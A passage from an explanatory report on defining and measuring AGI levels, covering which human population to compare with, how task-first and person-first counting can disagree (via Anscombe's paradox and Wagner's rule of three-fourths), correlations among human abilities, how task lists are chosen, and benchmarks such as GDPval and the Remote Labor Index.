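The researchers who ran the original simulation reject the 68th-percentile conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez, quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, considers first-time candidates the most accurate comparison. If the percentile is supposed to show how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer, he would instead use the candidates who passed.

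### Two populations in one profile

A profile becomes harder to read when its entries come from different groups. The two-task illustration by Morris, Altman and colleagues has this problem. Its results, in standard deviations above or below the human average (z-scores), are:

| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 |

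Assuming a bell curve, Gemini 3 Pro is at about the 99th percentile in mathematics and the 68th in visual reasoning. But Morris, Altman and colleagues describe the mathematics baseline as expert and the visual reasoning baseline as human, so the two percentiles compare the model with different groups of people.

The "experts" are students who qualified for the AIME. Areteem's *AIME Cutoffs and AMC 10/12 Awards* explains that students qualify by reaching a cut-off in an earlier contest. They are very good at competition mathematics but are not professional mathematicians. The visual baseline comes from *H-ARC* (2024), for which LeGris, Vong and colleagues recruited people aged 18 to 77 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and paid them $10 each to try the puzzles.

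Mixing populations makes the models look more even than they would against a single population. Suppose that one adult in 100 could qualify for the AIME, and that all of them would outscore everyone else. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank among contestants, about the 98th percentile, would then become the 99.98th among adults, or about 3.5 standard deviations above average. Because results are capped at 3, its mathematics score would rise from 1.99 to 3. Morris, Altman and colleagues measure unevenness by the spread of a model's z-scores, which for two tasks is half the distance between them. That spread would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.91 to about 1.27 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model would still look more even than the older one.

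It isn't obvious how to fix this. The puzzles are supposed to be new to whoever attempts them, so there may be no trained experts to compare a model with. Testing ordinary adults on the AIME would be possible but not very informative, because most would probably score close to zero.

The visual z-scores also don't measure a model's rank among people, though they appear to. They measure its position relative to the variation in puzzle difficulty, because the standard deviation behind them, 22.8 points, describes how much success rates differed from puzzle to puzzle. Each person received only five of the 400 puzzles, about ten people tried each one, and LeGris and colleagues averaged the success rates across puzzles.

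Individual results varied much more. LeGris and colleagues found that 16.7% of people solved none of the puzzles they tried and 33.8% solved all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, which the bell curve places above 16% of people. But everyone who solved none scored lower than the model, and so did anyone who solved one or two puzzles out of five, so its true rank among these participants was probably well above the 16th percentile. Some of the variation is luck, because five puzzles make a very short test.

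Dropouts make the percentile more uncertain. Of 946 participants, 242 left before finishing. If they had failed every remaining puzzle, the human average would have been 55.9% instead of 64.2%, and if they had solved every one, it would have been 68.9%. Assuming the same standard deviation, the bell-curve method would put Gemini 2.5 Pro at about the 26th percentile with the lower average and the 11th with the higher one.

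### A scale for the whole world

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose using all the people in the world as the single reference population. They estimate what share of humanity could answer each test question and convert that share into a difficulty level on a scale that applies to any test, rather than ranking systems directly.

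The level is L = −log_B(p), where p here is the share of people who would succeed, not the depth cut-off, and B is the base of the scale. Success is B times rarer with each extra level. With B = 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, one that 1% can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3. The paper also uses a version of the formula that puts every question half a level higher, but its written descriptions of the bands fit the simpler formula.

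Levels of this kind more clearly separate people at the top of the human range, whose percentiles are close together. If people who can answer a hard question can also answer all the easier ones, level 1 corresponds to the 90th percentile of humanity, level 2 to the 99th and level 3 to the 99.9th. The median person is at about level 0.3.

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start from existing results. Their five sources are:

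- PISA, an international school test of 15-year-olds.
- TIMSS, a mathematics and science test for fourth and eighth graders.
- ICAR, a set of reasoning tests whose main sample had an average age of 26 and was about three-quarters American.
- UK Biobank, a health study that recruited British adults aged 40 to 69 and gave many of them a two-minute reasoning test.
- ReliabilityBench, with answers from 189 people in the United States and Britain.

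Romero and colleagues then used five language models to estimate what percentage of the world's population would succeed on each question under similar conditions. Each prompt contained the question, a description of the people who took the test, and their success rate. One example is a PISA problem about walking speed that 19% of students solved. The prompt included instructions to consider people's ages, health and schooling, and how much they had forgotten since school. The researchers used 27 wordings of each prompt.

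They checked the method on a smaller problem whose answer they knew. A language model was given the success rate of one subgroup, such as men or the students of one country, and estimated the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for simply assuming that everyone does as well as the subgroup. On PISA, the average error was 9 to 11 points. On TIMSS, it was 12 to 16 points, compared with 12.9 for the simple assumption, so the language models added little or nothing. The models also ranked the TIMSS questions by difficulty less accurately than the simple assumption did.

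The accuracy of the TIMSS estimates depended heavily on the country. Their correlation with the true results was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues attribute this to cultural distance from the models' training material. This is a serious weakness in a method for estimating the abilities of the whole world, because most of the world is culturally distant from the English-speaking countries.

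Extrapolating from a test's participants to all of humanity is harder than anything in the check, and there is no true answer to compare the result with. The models' estimates also differed from each other. For the TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's world estimates differed from the students' results by about 9 percentage points on average, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45. At B = 10, an estimate that 50% of people can answer a question and an estimate that 5% can are a full level apart.

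The calibration did expose a problem with existing scales. Romero and colleagues started from a published set of rubrics for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, which assumed B = 10 throughout. They estimated a base of about 32 for volume (how long a task takes a competent person), about 5 for knowledge and about 1.3 for spatial reasoning. Going up two levels makes success about 1,000 times rarer in volume but only 1.6 times rarer in spatial reasoning. If these figures are even roughly right, "level 3" in one ability is not comparable with "level 3" in another until someone recalibrates the scales. However, the figures share the weakness of the world estimates, and some are based on few questions.

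Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the world's population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, which can make "human level" easier for an AI system to reach. They reply that the population only sets the units, much as an agreed length sets the metre. Evaluators can then compare schoolchildren, lawyers and AI systems on the same scale. This is a good answer for a measuring scale, but a definition of AGI still has to specify which group of people the system must match.

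### Skilled people or people in general

A comparison with skilled people is more useful for deciding whether to give a task to an AI system. Someone who needs a contract translated would otherwise hire a translator, so the system's rank among all adults is irrelevant to them. Morris, Altman and colleagues make the same point about safety, arguing that a system that might attack computer networks should be compared with expert programmers. A high percentile on specialist tasks is also far too easy to reach when the comparison is with the general population. Fewer than one adult in a hundred can read Norwegian, so a system that understood a few words on each page would be at the 99th percentile of the world's adults.

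The general population stays the same from task to task. If a system ranks at the 80th percentile of that population in translation and the 60th in arithmetic, it is further ahead of the same people in translation. With a separate skilled group for each task, the difference might only mean that translators are easier to beat than accountants. Evaluators also don't have to decide who counts as skilled, a choice that makes it easy to move a system up or down a level. Burnell and colleagues keep most of these benefits by using the same school-educated sample for every task. This sets a slightly higher standard on tasks people learn at school. In the town example, it lowered the system's rank from the 95th percentile to the 92nd.

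The two comparisons also fit different ideas of AGI. A system at the median of skilled adults on most tasks would be a competent translator, accountant, programmer and radiologist at once, which no person is. That is a sensible requirement if AGI means a machine that could do most of a society's work, but it is much more than a machine would need to match a typical person.

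## Whether people or tasks are counted first

A system can match the typical result on every task and still not match a typical person. The phrase "beats most people on most tasks" doesn't specify whether to count people or tasks first. An evaluator can check for each task whether the system beats most people, or check for each person whether the system beats that person on most tasks. Both methods use the same wins and losses, but they can lead to opposite conclusions.

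*Levels of AGI* starts with tasks, because it ranks the system among people on each task and then asks whether it reaches the required rank on most of them. Ngo's definition, in which a system outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks, could grammatically mean either. Three measures are easy to confuse:

- Task-first reading: on at least a share q of tasks, the system beats at least p percent of people. This is the counting rule.
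- Person-first reading: for at least p percent of people, the system beats that person on at least a share q of tasks.
- Pooled win rate: the share of all person-and-task comparisons that the system wins. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, reports a rate of this kind.

### Five people and three tasks

Suppose five people and an AI system all do the same three tasks, with no ties. The table shows who does better in each comparison.

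| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | System's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Person | Person | System | 1 of 3 |
| Person 2 | Person | System | Person | 1 of 3 |
| Person 3 | System | Person | Person | 1 of 3 |
| Person 4 | System | System | System | 3 of 3 |
| Person 5 | System | System | System | 3 of 3 |
| People the system beats | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 9 of 15 |

The system beats three of the five people on every task, so at p = 50 it earns the level under the task-first reading for any q, including 100%. But persons 1, 2 and 3 each beat it on two of the three tasks. Only the other two people lose to it on most tasks, so it misses the level under the person-first reading. Its pooled win rate is 60%.

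The verdicts differ because of how the wins are distributed. Six of the system's nine wins are against persons 4 and 5, although two wins against each would have been enough for a majority. The other three people each beat the system twice, which is just enough to come out ahead.

The opposite can also happen. If the rows are now tasks and the columns are people, there are five tasks and three people. The system beats each person on most of the tasks, three out of five. But on three of the tasks, two of the three people beat it. The system therefore reaches the level under person-first counting but not under task-first counting.

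A system can pass a task-first test with a low pooled win rate, or fail it with a high one. For example, a system that beats 51% of people on six tasks out of ten and nobody on the other four is above the median on most tasks, but its pooled win rate is only 30.6%. A system that beats everyone on four tasks and 49% of people on the other six has a pooled win rate of 69.4%, but it is above the median on only four tasks. When every task has the same number of people, the pooled win rate is the system's average percentile, so a requirement on it is a mean rule.

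### A guarantee from voting theory

The five-person case comes from the study of elections. In *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe showed that most voters can be outvoted on most issues even though the majority wins every vote. In an example from Plus magazine, five people vote on whether to decorate the house, tidy the garden and buy a television. Ali wants the first two, Bob wants the last two, and Carla wants the decorating and the television. Each proposal fails by three votes to two, so three of the five people lose on two of the three issues.

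Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, use a case with the same structure and point out that, oddly, a proposal to reverse all three decisions at once would win a majority, because three voters prefer the reversed package.

The same arithmetic applies to AI if each issue is replaced with a task and each voter on the winning side with a person the system beats, because it requires only a grid in which every entry is a win or a loss. Anscombe and the later voting theorists did not write about AGI levels, and this application is the report's own.

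Voting theory also limits how much the two readings can disagree. Wagner (1984), in *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox*, proved a general bound for two fractions, α and β, each between 0 and 1. Applied to AI systems, the bound means that if the pooled win rate is at least 1 − αβ, then at most a share β of people can beat the system on more than a share α of the tasks.

The proof only requires counting the system's losses in two ways:

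1. With N people and K tasks there are N × K comparisons. If the system wins at least a share 1 − αβ of them, it loses at most αβNK.
2. Suppose that more than βN people each beat it on more than αK tasks. Together, those people alone would give it more than βN × αK = αβNK losses.
3. That is more than the total number of losses in step 1, so there cannot be that many such people.

Setting both α and β to one half gives 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. Wagner had published this rule of three-fourths a year earlier, in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths* (1983). A system with a pooled win rate of at least 75% can't lose to a majority of people on a majority of tasks. In the five-person example the rate is 60%, so the rule does not apply.

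A threshold much below 75% would still allow a majority of people to beat the system on a majority of tasks. For example, with 101 people and 101 tasks, 51 people could each beat the system on 51 tasks while nobody else beats it on any. If those 2,601 losses are spread evenly, no task has more than 26. The system then beats at least 75 of the 101 people on every task, which puts it at the 74th percentile or higher on each one.

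Baharav and colleagues extended the rule to issues of unequal importance. If each comparison is weighted by the importance of its task, a pooled win rate of 75% gives the same protection, even if each person weights the tasks differently. A system that reaches the 75th percentile on every task has a pooled win rate of at least 75% on any subset of those tasks, so there is no subset on which most people beat it on most tasks.

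### What the levels would need

Few definitions of AGI mention a pooled win rate, but p and q guarantee a minimum for it. A system that only just earns a level under the counting rule beats p percent of people on the tasks it passes. In the worst case, it beats nobody on the tasks it fails, as when a text-only model is given tasks that require looking at pictures. Its pooled win rate is then p × q, with p written as a fraction.

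This reaches 3/4 only if q is at least 0.75 / p. That minimum is 5/6, or about 83%, at p = 90% (the Expert cut-off) and about 76% at p = 99%. At p = 50% it would be 150%, so no breadth cut-off is enough. Even a system that passes every task at the median may lose to most people on most tasks, as the five-person case shows.

Wagner's bound is sufficient but not always necessary, and counting the worst case directly gives a lower requirement. In that case, everyone beats the system on the share 1 − q of tasks that it fails. To be ahead on more than half of all tasks, a person must also beat it on passed tasks that make up more than q − 1/2 of all tasks. The system's losses on passed tasks amount to q(1 − p) of all comparisons. These losses are too few to put a majority of people ahead if q(1 − p) ≤ (q − 1/2) / 2, which rearranges to q ≥ 1 / (4p − 2) when p is above one half.

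| Depth cut-off (p) | Breadth cut-off (q) from the rule of three-fourths | Breadth cut-off (q) from the direct count |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | None is enough | None is enough |
| 75 | 100% | 100% |
| 90 | 83.3% | 62.5% |
| 99 | 75.8% | 51.0% |

The difference between 60% and 62.5% matters at p = 90. For example, a system compared with 100 people on 100 tasks could lose to everyone on 40 tasks and to ten people on each of the other 60. It would then pass 60% of tasks at the 90th percentile. The 600 losses on the passed tasks could be distributed so that 54 people each beat it on 11 of them. Those people also beat it on the 40 tasks where it loses to everyone, for a total of 51 tasks each. If "most tasks" means 60%, this system counts as an Expert AGI even though more than half of the people outperform it on more than half of the tasks.

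The protection in the table is also modest, since it only rules out defeat by a majority. A system at the 90th percentile on every task loses 10% of its comparisons with individual people. If those losses are concentrated among people who each beat it on just over half of the tasks, up to 20% of people can beat it on most tasks. Only the other 80% are certain not to, rather than the 90% a reader might expect.

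### When the order makes no difference

The task-first and person-first readings always give the same verdict if the tasks can be put in an order where each person beats the system on every task after some point and on none before it. This point can differ from person to person, so the system beats fewer people on later tasks. It beats p percent of people on the task that completes a share q of the order exactly when p percent of people have their turning point after that task, which means it beats those same people on at least a share q of the tasks.

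In voting theory, this ladder is a special case of what Baharav and colleagues call single-switch preferences, which rule out Anscombe's paradox under more general conditions. They also show that the chance of a random grid having this pattern approaches zero as the numbers of voters and issues grow. People's abilities are not random, but the ladder easily fails when people specialize. If an accountant beats the system at bookkeeping and loses to it at translation, while a translator does the reverse, no order of those two tasks works for both people.

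### Above the median on all ten faculties

In the cognitive framework of March 2026, Burnell and colleagues write that a system scoring above the sample median on all ten faculties shows that it can match the cognitive capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". This is a claim about people as well as percentiles. Their method gives each person a score on every faculty, so an evaluator could check the claim directly once the data exist.

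The demanding interpretation is that the system beats the same half of the sample on all ten faculties. A system barely above the median on each faculty beats a person on all ten only if that person is below the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, this would be true of 1 person in 1,024. If they were perfectly correlated, so that people ranked in the same order on every faculty, it would be true of one person in two. The claim is therefore true on this interpretation only if the abilities are perfectly correlated or the system is well above the median.

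A looser interpretation is that the system is ahead of a person on at least five of ten faculties. The system barely above the median would manage this against 62% of people if the faculties are independent, and against 50% if they are perfectly correlated. If the requirement is six faculties, an outright majority, the figure for independent faculties falls to 38%, so the choice between five and six decides whether the statement is true.

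Neither of those figures is guaranteed for an arbitrary population, as an example with twelve people and ten faculties shows. If the system loses to six people on each faculty, it has 60 losses in total, which could be spread so that ten people each beat it on six faculties. The system would then do at least as well as half of the sample on every faculty, yet five sixths of the sample would each beat it on most faculties. Human abilities probably don't follow such a contrived pattern, but percentiles alone cannot rule it out.

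The statement is safest if it only means that, on each faculty separately, at least half of the sample does no better than the system. This task-first reading follows directly from the system being above the median on each faculty. It does not show whether the people who are behind the system on one faculty are also behind it on others.

The corresponding claim, that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties can match almost anyone in the sample, is much better supported. At most 1% of people beat the system on any one faculty, so at most 10% beat it on at least one, even if a different group does so each time. The system therefore matches or beats at least 90% of people on all ten. The figure is 90.4% (0.99¹⁰) if the faculties are independent and 99% if they are perfectly correlated.

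By the same argument, a system would have to reach the 95th percentile on each of the ten faculties to be certain of meeting the demanding interpretation, which requires beating half of the sample on all ten. The 5% who outperform it could be different people for each faculty, and together they would make up half of the sample. If the faculties were independent, about the 93rd percentile would be enough.

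### How closely human abilities go together

Real populations lie somewhere between independence and perfect correlation. A correlation of 0 means that a person's rank on one ability gives no clue to their rank on another, and 1 means that the scores rise and fall in perfect step. For abilities that all have the same correlation ρ with each other and follow a bell curve, the share of people below the median on all n of them has a known formula. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, give it as

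f(n, ρ) = E[Φ(Z√(ρ/(1 − ρ)))ⁿ].

Z is a component shared by all of a person's abilities, such as general ability, with the sign chosen so that a high Z means low ability. Φ converts Z into the chance of being below the median on one ability. Raising that chance to the power n gives the chance of being below the median on all n abilities, and E averages the result over the population.

The formula becomes simple at ρ = 0.5, where each score is the sum of a shared component and a separate one of equal spread. A person is below the median on all ten abilities when their shared weakness is greater than the largest of their ten separate strengths. These eleven numbers are independent draws from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and the probability that the shared weakness is largest is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

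By symmetry, the same number of people are above the median on all ten. The table shows the results for a system barely above the median on each.

| Correlation between abilities | People the system beats on all ten | People who beat the system on all ten | People ahead on some and behind on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 0.30 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 92.8% |
| 0.50 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 81.8% |
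| 0.52 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 80.4% |
| 0.66 | 15.4% | 15.4% | 69.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Published correlations suggest that the middle rows are the most realistic. *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences* (Bryan and Mayer, 2020) combined 60 articles on abilities such as verbal knowledge, quantitative reasoning and spatial reasoning. The average correlation between abilities was 0.52 to 0.66, depending on the statistical model. At those values, the system would beat far fewer than half of people on all ten abilities, about 10 to 15%.

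The formula assumes that all the correlations are equal, but they are not. In *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, Bryan and Mayer (2021) analysed 87 studies and separated people-centered abilities, which are used to reason about people, from thing-centered abilities, which are used to reason about numbers, shapes and abstract patterns. Thing-centered abilities had an average correlation of 0.74 with each other. People-centered abilities averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.29 with thing-centered abilities. A profile that includes social cognition alongside reasoning and perception, like the one from Burnell and colleagues, will therefore contain some weakly correlated pairs.

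Those figures probably also overstate how closely actual test scores correlate, because the 2021 analysis corrected them to estimate what error-free tests would have shown. Chance errors in real tests make a person's ranks less consistent from test to test. However, 58 of the 87 studies used college students. A group with a narrower range of ability than the general population usually shows weaker correlations, so a representative sample might show stronger ones.

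Data on individual test-takers give a rough check. According to *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery*, 62.4% of the children and adolescents in a reference sample scored at or below the 25th percentile on at least one of five tests. The figure would be about 76% if the tests were independent and 25% if they were perfectly correlated. In the bell-curve model, a correlation of about 0.35 between tests reproduces the 62.4%. With ten tests at that correlation, about 5% of people would score below the median on every test.

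Education reduces this unevenness but doesn't remove it. In *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults*, 36.0% of adults with at least 16 years of education scored at or below the 16th percentile on at least one test from the same battery, compared with 49.2% of those with 12 years. A sample limited to people who finished secondary school, like the one Burnell and colleagues propose, would still include many people with a marked weakness in some area.

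These estimates are approximate because nobody has measured the ten faculties together in one large sample. They differ by a factor of three or four, but all are well below 50%. Compared with most individuals, a system barely above the median on every faculty would be better at some and worse at others. It would also be unusual by human standards, since only the share of people given in the table's third column are above the median on all ten.

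### When nobody does every task

The person-first reading requires data from people who have each done all the tasks. Burnell and colleagues would have such data if each participant completed the whole set. Large studies can easily lose this information by dividing the tasks among participants. LeGris and colleagues gave each person only five of their 400 visual puzzles, so the results show how many people solved each puzzle, but not how many people a system would beat on most of the puzzles.

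In *Levels of AGI*, the difficulty comes from the definition itself, which gives each task its own group of skilled adults. Hardly anyone belongs to every group, so an evaluator has nobody whose results across all the tasks can be compared with the system's. The person-first reading is therefore undefined, but the task-first reading and a pooled win rate still work.

Having everyone attempt every task would make the comparison well defined, but it would also change what the level means. Suppose a town has ten trades with 100 workers each, and each worker beats the system at their own trade and loses to it at the other nine. Compared with the skilled group for each task, the system is at the 0th percentile on all ten and reaches no level. If all 1,000 workers attempt all ten tasks, the system beats 900 of them on each, which puts it at the 90th percentile. It also beats every worker on nine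 of the ten tasks, but no one would hire it in any trade over a person who does that work.

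## Which tasks are counted

The town with ten trades had a fixed list of tasks, but "most cognitive tasks" has no definite meaning until someone lists the tasks, decides where one ends and the next begins, and decides how much each should count. *Levels of AGI* leaves these choices open. Meredith Ringel Morris, the paper's lead author, calls working out the right tasks "an active area of research" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*.

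### Splitting and merging tasks

Suppose a system passes four of seven tasks, or 57%, which is a majority. One of the three tasks it fails is video editing. An evaluator who wants more detail splits video editing into three tasks: cutting the footage, mixing the sound and adding captions. If the system fails all three, it passes four of nine tasks, or 44%, and no longer has a majority, even though the system has not changed.

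Other ways of redrawing the same list push the share up.

| Change to the list | Tasks passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Split a failed task into three failures | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| Split a failed task into two passes and a failure | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| Split a passed task into three passes | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| Merge two failed tasks into one | 4 of 6 | 67% |

Weights can prevent the drop to 44%. The weighted share is the total weight of the passed tasks divided by the total weight of all tasks. Suppose each of the seven original tasks has a weight of 1, and the weight of video editing is split equally among its three parts. If the system fails all three parts, it still passes 4 out of 7. But if it can cut footage and add captions, it passes 4⅔ out of 7, which is 67% again. The share rises because the system now gets credit for cutting and captions, whereas before, bad sound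 was enough to fail the whole task.

Overlapping tasks cause a similar problem. Eight of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues propose are basic building blocks, such as attention and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. A system that reasons badly will probably solve problems badly too, so one weakness can count twice. This doesn't matter if the system has to pass all ten, because a single failure disqualifies it. With q at 90%, however, it can fail one but not two.

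A task also includes the conditions under which it is done. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers in your head is a different task from doing it with a calculator. A reader of Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* objected that a mathematician with pencil and paper is far more capable than one without, and more capable still with mathematical software. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues leave open whether the people being compared should have tools, and suggest that it may depend on the task. For a self-driving car, they think a driver with no modern safety aids would be the wrong comparison, because real drivers have some. An evaluator who lists a task both with and without tools doubles the weight of whatever skill it needs.

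### Tasks and whole occupations

A large task is usually harder to pass than any one of its parts. Suppose ten occupations consist of ten tasks each, and a system fails one task in every occupation. It passes 90% of the tasks but cannot do any of the occupations from start to finish. If all ten failures were in the same occupation, it would still pass 90% of the tasks, but it could do nine of the ten occupations.

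The choice between tasks and occupations should matter much less when the requirement is 100%, since a machine that can do every task can do every occupation if an occupation is nothing more than its tasks. But AI researchers have forecast very different dates for the two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but did not give a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable until 2116.

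Earlier surveys found gaps larger than 69 years. The previous year's dates were 2060 for all tasks and 2164 for all jobs, and the 2017 paper that dropped "most" from its definition put all tasks about 45 years away and all jobs about 120.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the difference, but they say it looks like an effect of the wording. Different respondents answered the two questions, so the difference doesn't show that any one researcher held both views. Before the question about all occupations, respondents also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, which probably brought hard cases to mind. "Every task" may instead suggest the sort of short, self-contained exercises that AI researchers use as tests.

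The dates are outdated, since these researchers answered before most of the systems in this section existed. The effect of the wording is still a reason for caution about definitions that use "most". If experts interpret two nearly equivalent questions so differently when the share is 100%, they have even more room to differ when a definition allows an unstated number of failures.

### A list with no end

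No finite list of tasks can be complete, because there are infinitely many possible tasks. Multiplying 2 by 3 is one task, multiplying 2 by 4 is another, and so on. There are also infinitely many pictures to draw, so a system that can multiply but can't draw passes infinitely many tasks and fails infinitely many.

If a list of tasks is endless, the share that a system can do may depend on the order of the list. Suppose a system can do every multiplication on the list but none of the drawings. If multiplications and drawings alternate, its share settles at 50%. If three multiplications come before each drawing, it settles at 75%, even though both lists eventually include the same tasks.

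An evaluator can calculate a definite share of tasks that a system can do by giving each kind of task a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%. Another way is to sample, for example by picking a random worker and a random working hour and testing the system on whatever that person was doing. This weights activities by the hours they fill, without anyone having to list them all, though a small sample adds chance error. A random sample of professions could still give a different majority, because a machine might be able to do the jobs of most workers but not most professions.

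Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, and that these tasks make up 34% of working hours. If they also make up three-quarters of the time spent on physical tasks, then physical tasks take up about 45% of working hours, and a definition limited to non-physical tasks, such as the one in *Levels of AGI*, leaves out nearly half of paid work.

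Anthropic estimates that about 80% of job tasks by working time are "exposed" to robots or language models. Exposure is a much weaker condition than performance at the median worker's level, so the estimate doesn't measure how many tasks machines can do that well. Robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks, so adding "more cheaply" to a definition, as the AI Impacts surveys do, can exclude almost all of the physical tasks a machine would otherwise pass.

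### Four sources of tasks

Morris, Altman and colleagues compare several ways of choosing what to test and find that each suits different readers. The table adapts their comparison but separates economic value from actual use, which they treat together.

| Source of tasks | Number of entries | Who is likely to prefer it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive faculties | About ten to twenty | Researchers and companies tracking progress toward AGI | Abilities that people lack, and proof of practical usefulness |
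| Catalogues of work | 232 activities in O*NET, about 14,000 skills in ESCO | Users and companies deciding what a model is good for | Most unpaid activities, and work too new for the catalogue |
| Tasks weighted by economic value | Depends on the sectors chosen | Businesses, investors and economists | Abilities with no clear price |
| Tasks people give to AI | As many as the usage records contain | Policymakers | Work that people don't try to hand over |

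A short list of cognitive faculties is easy to read, but its broad categories can hide weaknesses. Lists of the same length can also differ in what they count. Todd describes a 2025 proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and more than 20 others that lists ten abilities. GPT-5 scored 57% on it, where 100% represents the human level, and speed was one of its weak points. Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, but they leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and networks. They want evaluators to measure it separately, along with propensities such as risk-taking.

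It is also unclear how well strong results on either list would predict useful work. Morris, Altman and colleagues say that users and policymakers will find cognitive profiles hard to interpret until someone has tested how the profiles relate to such work. Burnell and colleagues agree that cognitive tests can't replace trials of the job a system is supposed to do.

Catalogues of work could supply a list of tasks to count. O*NET is the United States government's database of occupations, and ESCO is the European Commission's classification of skills and occupations. ESCO lists about 60 times as many skills as O*NET lists activities, so an evaluator who switches from O*NET to ESCO divides work into far more tasks. Testing all 14,000 of ESCO's skills is impractical, but Morris, Altman and colleagues warn that a shorter selection may not have a principled basis. Skills also vary between cultures,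 and AI itself may change which ones people learn and use.

Economic value gives a reason to count some tasks more than others, and it fits OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of "economically valuable work". But AI can change the prices used to measure that value. Suppose a system can do tasks that account for $60 of every $100 people spend. If AI halves the price of those tasks and people buy no more of them than before, they account for $30 out of $70, or 43%, so the system no longer has a majority even though it can still do the same tasks.

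Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from the occupational database O*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable models are worth paying for. Their benchmark therefore covers eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology and quantitative trading, and omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at the benchmark's launch in November 2026.

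That choice is sensible for tracking models at the frontier of their most profitable uses, but it can't support a claim about most human work, which Kan and colleagues deliberately left out.

Usage records have a different bias. People soon stop asking a system to do things it does badly, so the remaining requests lean towards its strengths. If a system fails 25 of every 100 requests, and users stop making half of the requests it fails, 12.5 failures remain among 87.5 requests, or about 14%. The success rate rises from 75% to 86% although the system has not improved. Morris, Altman and colleagues add that a measure based on use always lags behind what the models can do.

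### Three benchmarks and what they count

The choice of tasks greatly affects the scores of real systems. *GDPval* and the *Remote Labor Index* both test AI on paid digital work and compare the results with a professional's. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn to handle unfamiliar environments.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) takes tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that each occupation has 30 tasks, for a total of 1,320, and that a task takes a professional about seven hours. Expert judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. A simple average over these tasks gives an occupation with ten thousand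 workers the same weight as one with a million.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the top score at launch, 47.6%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

OpenAI has built a follow-up, GDPval v2, from longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on it, but gives no absolute score. The newer models also appear on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, where Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866 and the runner-up has 1857. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means that judges would prefer the leader's work about 51% of the time. These ratings compare models with each other and don't measure how often either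 model matches a professional.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses whole freelance projects. 358 freelancers on the website Upwork supplied jobs they had completed, and the researchers kept 240 of them. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and include product animations, floor plans and music. The index excludes physical labour, work that needs contact with a client, and work whose success can only be judged over time. The projects took freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5.

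A system passes a project if human evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system passed 2.5% of projects at launch. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%, Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%. The Center also tried an AI judge, which ranked the models well but was too lenient. It passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure.

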